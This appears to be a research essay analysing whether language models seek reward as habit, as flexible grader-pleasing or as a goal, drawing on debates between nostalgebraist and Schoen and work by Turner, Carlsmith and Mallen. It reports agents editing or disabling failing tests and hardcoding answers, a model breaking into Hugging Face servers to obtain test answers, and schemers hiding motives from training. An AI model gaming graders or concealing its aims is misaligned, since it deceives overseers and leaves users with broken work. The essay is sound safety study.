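Whichever route o3's training took, it could have left the model with any of several dispositions, and the same transcript could come from any of them. One is a habit, an action that was rewarded in training and that the model now takes without using any belief about reward. Another is a flexible practice of working out what the grader will score highly and doing it. The model might also value reward for its own sake, and choose a high score even if nothing else came of it.

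### A model that edits failing tests

Suppose a coding agent is fixing a bug and edits a failing test until it passes. Such behavior is common. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from an AI safety research institute, describes agents that hardcode answers to automated tests or exploit the tests themselves, sometimes while mentioning the instruction not to. It also cites a finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes contained a written rationale. But a rationale doesn't establish the model's motive, because a model with a fixed habit could write one for something it was going to do anyway.

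It is more informative to change what the agent believes about its grader. The table assumes that the agent believes what it hears.

| What the agent learns | Habit of editing tests | Practice of pleasing the grader | Reward as a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader runs its own clean copy of the tests | Edits the test anyway | Leaves the test alone and looks for code that the clean copy will accept | Does the same |
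| Nobody will score this work | Edits the test anyway | Has no grader to please, so its other aims decide | Looks for another source of reward, or acts on the chance that someone is scoring it after all |
| It can give itself full marks and leave the bug in place | Edits the test anyway | Depends on why it pleases graders | Takes the marks |

An agent can consult the grader without having reward as its goal. For example, an agent that reads the tests to find out what counts as a fixed bug would turn down marks it could get without fixing anything, because its goal is to fix the bug.

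The late o3 checkpoint mostly stopped breaking its promise once synthetic documents had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. A fixed habit would have continued, so its promise-breaking was more than a habit.

Habit and pursuit can overlap. Psychologists distinguish habits of action, such as braking at a red light, from habits of adopting a goal. For example, someone in the habit of exercising will look for a gym in an unfamiliar town. An agent could likewise automatically adopt the goal of pleasing the grader whenever a task looks like a test, and then pursue it with great ingenuity.

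### Reflexes and reward-pursuit

In 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist drew a similar distinction between "reward-instilled reflexes" and "flexible reward-pursuit". Pursuit changes when the model learns from its context that different behavior would earn reward, whereas a reflex stays the same. He thinks the distinction roughly matches whether the model has to reason about what to do. But models can reason without writing anything down, so changing the context and watching the behavior is an easier test.

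He illustrates a hacking reflex with an imaginary case. If every training sandbox had the same security hole, a model could learn the one command that exploited it. On a real user's machine, the model would keep trying that command. The command would fail because it refers to a directory that doesn't exist there. The failed attempts would be annoying, but an agent like that could never break into an unfamiliar system.

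According to nostalgebraist, nearly all the annoying things models do in everyday use are reflexes. His main example is the verbal tics of Claude Fable 5. A user can tell the model that a turn of phrase grates, and it will agree, accurately explain why the phrase doesn't work on this user, and then use it again. A model trying to please the user would stop, and so would one trying to convince a crude judge that the user was pleased, since the judge could see the complaints.

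He finds models pursuing reward in episodes that look graded, such as benchmarks and training problems. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, could not give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a meaningful score on one of its main tests because the model cheated so much. In another incident, an OpenAI model broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. It used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws. A reflex would not be enough for such an attack, because an attacker has to adapt when an exploit fails.

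Yet nostalgebraist used Sol almost daily and never saw it cheat. Much of this work was discussion of software design, which has no answer key. But when it wrote code for him, it didn't tamper with the tests either, and he often had to push it to delete tests that were no longer needed.

He also describes an informal experiment, which he calls anecdotal evidence. When he has a Claude model improve something against a score from an automated judge, it tends to find solutions that satisfy the judge but miss the purpose of the task. When he removes the score and gives the model the judge's rubric as a guide, the results are closer to what he wanted. The criteria are the same in both versions, so if the effect is real, the visible score itself brings out the pursuit of reward.

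### Schoen's objections

Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote OpenAI's metagaming study, replied that nostalgebraist's thesis was empirically wrong and gave too much weight to one person's experience. He and others see models reward hack fairly regularly in ordinary coding work. He also cited the contrastive-belief experiments, in which models changed their behavior to suit what they believed the grader would reward.

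They also disagreed about where Sol's skill at software design came from. Nostalgebraist thought it came from training on checkable problems and found it remarkable that the skill carried over to design discussions without the cheating. Schoen thought it more likely that the developers had trained design skill directly, since having one model grade another's work against a model-written rubric seems to be standard practice. If so, Sol's good behavior in design discussions is weaker evidence of how far cheating spreads from checkable tasks.

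In response, nostalgebraist said he was already convinced that models adapt to graders, and had cited the same experiments in his essay. His claim was that such behavior depends on context. Schoen considered this far weaker than the essay's general impression, and more reasonable. Højmark and colleagues also allow for this dependence on context. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given set of inputs, because a model may rely on simple rules for satisfying users in chat and still reason about graders in agentic tasks that resemble its training.

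The remaining dispute is mostly about how often ordinary use leads models to pursue reward. One reader described writing a few hundred tests, telling an agent to keep working until they all passed, and returning hours later to a report of success. The agent had decided that 15 of the tests were impossible and disabled them, and had hardcoded the answers to 10 others. This was ordinary use, which supports Schoen. But a loop that ends when every test passes closely resembles a graded episode, where nostalgebraist expects trouble.

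The reader instead explained the misbehavior by saying that models misbehave on long runs without supervision. Most training episodes are also long and unsupervised, so people can't separate this explanation from the effect of a visible score through everyday experience. An experimenter could separate them by giving agents long unsupervised tasks with no score and short supervised tasks with a prominent score.

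The two also argued about metagaming, and whether it is clear when scoring lies outside the story in a prompt. nostalgebraist objected that one author may set a task without thinking about grading, while another sets an identically worded task and expects the model to consider how someone will assess it. The model can tell which author it is dealing with only by reasoning about the author, which already counts as metagaming. In one of the study's transcripts, the question put to the model is whether a text is part of its developers' oversight.

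Schoen agreed that the field needs better definitions and that he should have explained that transcript more fully. He thought other cases were clearer, such as a model that decides not to cheat on a capability test because a monitor might be watching, even though the task mentions no monitor. The objection weakens counts of metagaming, which depend on what a judge classifies as metagaming. It matters less for the contrastive-belief experiments, which measure only whether behavior changes with the belief.

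### Turner's test for a reward optimizer

A model can pursue reward flexibly without having reward as its goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner gives a test for whether reward is the goal. A "reward optimizer" reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. A diner who passed this test would choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. To pass, the coding agent would have to choose full marks with the bug still there over a working program with a score of zero.

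Turner notes that an agent can meet this definition without representing reward at all. An agent that edits every failing test purely out of habit gets a passing score and a broken program each time. The word "reliably" must therefore cover unfamiliar situations, where the habit no longer leads to reward.

An agent can pass the test once without reward being its main aim. Turner guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, but he thinks such motives are usually weak in people.

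The broken-promises experiment comes close to this test. When the late o3 checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty and that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done, it usually gave up the task for the reward. The copy with the opposite beliefs usually broke its promise, so respect for honesty can't be the whole reason. On this task, at least, the model put the grader's approval ahead of both finishing the work and obeying its developers, though the result doesn't show why it wanted that approval.

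### Reward for its own sake or for a further end

In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used the term "reward-on-the-episode seeker" for a model that values reward on the current episode for its own sake. By "episode" he meant the stretch of activity over which training directly pushes the model to do well. This is often a single conversation or coding attempt, but it needn't be what developers call an episode.

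Other models might seek reward as a means to another goal. In a common story that Carlsmith examines, developers train a model to collect gold coins, and it comes to want coins in general, including after the episode ends. Later it learns how training works and realizes that training would change its goal if it scored poorly, so it aims for high reward to protect its desire for coins. Carlsmith calls such a model a schemer.

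Both models are reward-seekers by the measure that Højmark and colleagues use, since both do what they believe the grader rewards. The policy gradient can't easily separate them either. We can reuse the formula $p(1-p)(Q_1 - Q_0)$, where $p$ is now the probability that a model acts from a desire for reward itself and $1-p$ is the probability that it acts from a desire for coins. If both motives lead to the same code, $Q_1$ equals $Q_0$ and the push is zero.

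A small difference might remain because the schemer has to do extra reasoning about its long-term goal. If the two motives are equally common and this reasoning lowers the success rate by half a percentage point, the push toward wanting reward itself is 0.25 × 0.005 = 0.00125. The push toward a remark that raised the success rate by ten percentage points would be 20 times as large.

Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, expects that the schemer's extra reasoning might gradually disappear, since training never requires it. The update rule only weakly supports this. If a computation makes no difference to reward, its average update is zero, so it would remain unless something else weakened it, such as a length penalty or interference from other learning.

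Mallen argues that reward-on-the-episode seekers belong to a larger family called fitness-seekers. A fitness-seeker's goal is for its behavior to be the kind that survives training and selection, or something that leads almost directly to that. One type pursues reward on the episode. Another pursues only the reward that follows its current action, which is the same goal when the only reward arrives at the end. A third, which Mallen calls a deployment influence-seeker, aims to have developers choose it for real work and will give up reward if necessary.

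Unlike a schemer, an influence-seeker wants to be chosen as an end in itself. Mallen suggests that a schemer could become an influence-seeker by losing track of why it wanted to be chosen. This is one way for a means to become an end, which Turner's pizza story left unexplained. The change requires no new reward for the end itself, because the model only has to lose a reason that had stopped mattering.

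The family could also explain the contrast nostalgebraist saw. Some fitness-seekers might always act as if they were in training. Others might care about reward in proportion to how likely they think it is that they are in training, and act on their other motives when talking to a user.

Models that want reward for its own sake can differ in whose reward they want. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* contrasts a model that cares about reward in its current episode with one that cares about reward for every copy that shares its weights. The post argues that a small update may be enough to turn one into the other, because both want reward and differ mainly in what they count as themselves.

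Training can tell these two apart only when episodes affect one another. For example, developers may reward a model separately for honestly confessing what it did in an earlier episode. A model that cares about all its copies might hide a hack so that developers don't fix the loophole, and would lose the reward for confessing. If episodes are isolated, this pressure disappears. Among near-future reward-seekers of these types, the post tentatively gives 55% to models that want reward only on the episode, 25% to models that want it more broadly and hide this during training to protect their goal, and 20% to models that want it more broadly and don't hide it.

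### Honest tests and a model trained to hack

Mallen proposes what he calls an honest test to separate some of these motives. Developers give a model real control over its own weights and training inside an isolated container, and tell it the truth about the arrangement. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers will then refuse to deploy it. An influence-seeker or a schemer should decline, but a well-behaved model would too, so declining does little to distinguish between them.

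The model also has to believe the offer. It might suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train against what it did. If developers do train against what the model does in such tests, it may learn not to trust the tests, or training may replace a reward-seeker with something harder to detect.

An experiment at Anthropic produced what may be the clearest case of a reward-on-the-episode seeker. The company's August 2026 risk report describes it, and Schoen quotes the report in the comments on *RL creates split personas*. Researchers trained an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. The resulting model, "Hacker-Opus", took harmful or deceptive actions when it believed they would earn high reward on the current episode. It appeared aligned when nothing suggested it was being graded, and the researchers saw no sign that it sought reward beyond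 the episode.

Hacker-Opus also didn't cover for copies of itself when the researchers used it to monitor for reward hacking. Mallen's account predicts this, since a monitor that cares only about its own reward has nothing to gain from protecting another copy. The model didn't seem to know that it tended to hack, so asking it about its motives would not have helped. The researchers deliberately trained it on hacks, so the experiment shows that a model can end up this way but not how often ordinary training produces such a model.

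*RL creates split personas* instead explains such behavior by proposing that reinforcement learning gives a model different characters for different contexts, so no single agent has to work out what each grader rewards. One reader compared the behavior to addiction, in which an urge overrides the model's usual character and the model then finds reasons to give in. Another reported that models often answer honestly if they are interrupted while cheating and asked whether they are doing what they should. That fits the idea of separate characters, because such a question rarely comes up in training episodes where hacking is rewarded.

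A participant in the discussion proposed an experiment in which researchers would train a model that often reasons about graders to use very simple language whenever the user mentions a giraffe. They would then check whether the model explains the simple language as something the grader wants. If it does, training may have attached the new behavior to the model's idea of the grader. Otherwise, the model may just have learned a habit of using simple language when a user mentions a giraffe.

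### Whether the late o3 checkpoint wanted reward

When Schoen and his colleagues first examined o3's reasoning at the end of its capabilities training, many people responded that the model was "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and therefore less worrying. Schoen thinks the right conclusion is "we can't tell what it is". The traditional way to find out would be an honest test, but almost any mention of reward led the model to reason at length about what the testers wanted it to think they wanted, and its answers then fit nearly any interpretation.

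One reader replied that the odd-or-even environment already works much like an honest test. The late checkpoint openly chose the rewarded number against the user's instructions. A model that had long-term plans, or wanted developers to deploy it, would be very unwise to reveal its motives over something so trivial, so the reader thought only something close to a reward-on-the-episode seeker would do it.

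Schoen didn't accept that the model was choosing reward even though doing so would expose it. It often reasoned that nobody would catch it, that the testers secretly intended the hack, or that a warning was a bluff. It also hadn't had any safety training yet, so it had little reason to treat looking misaligned as a risk. A model with a long-term goal could have learned during training that pursuing reward directly works, and stopped thinking about the goal in most situations. It might even judge, correctly in Schoen's view, that developers wouldn't do major retraining because of one toy task.

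He doesn't think this checkpoint was coherently pursuing a long-term goal, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks. He worries that people will see loose evidence of reward-seeking in a few contexts and conclude that a model has no further aim.

The reader's argument is convincing against a careful schemer, which would have no reason to take such a small prize. It is weaker against a model that pursues reward out of habit and rarely considers the further aim that reward serves, since that model would take the prize too. To distinguish this model from one that wants reward for its own sake, researchers would have to make high reward hinder that aim and make the model believe that it does.

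Fine-tuning on synthetic documents might achieve that, because it doesn't depend on the model trusting a prompt. One copy could learn that high scores protect a model from retraining, and another that high scores lead to retraining. A model that wanted reward on the episode for its own sake would aim for a high score in both cases, while one that used reward to protect some other goal should not aim for one in the second case, if it still consulted that goal. Højmark and colleagues varied what the grader rewards, but not what happens to a model after it scores well.
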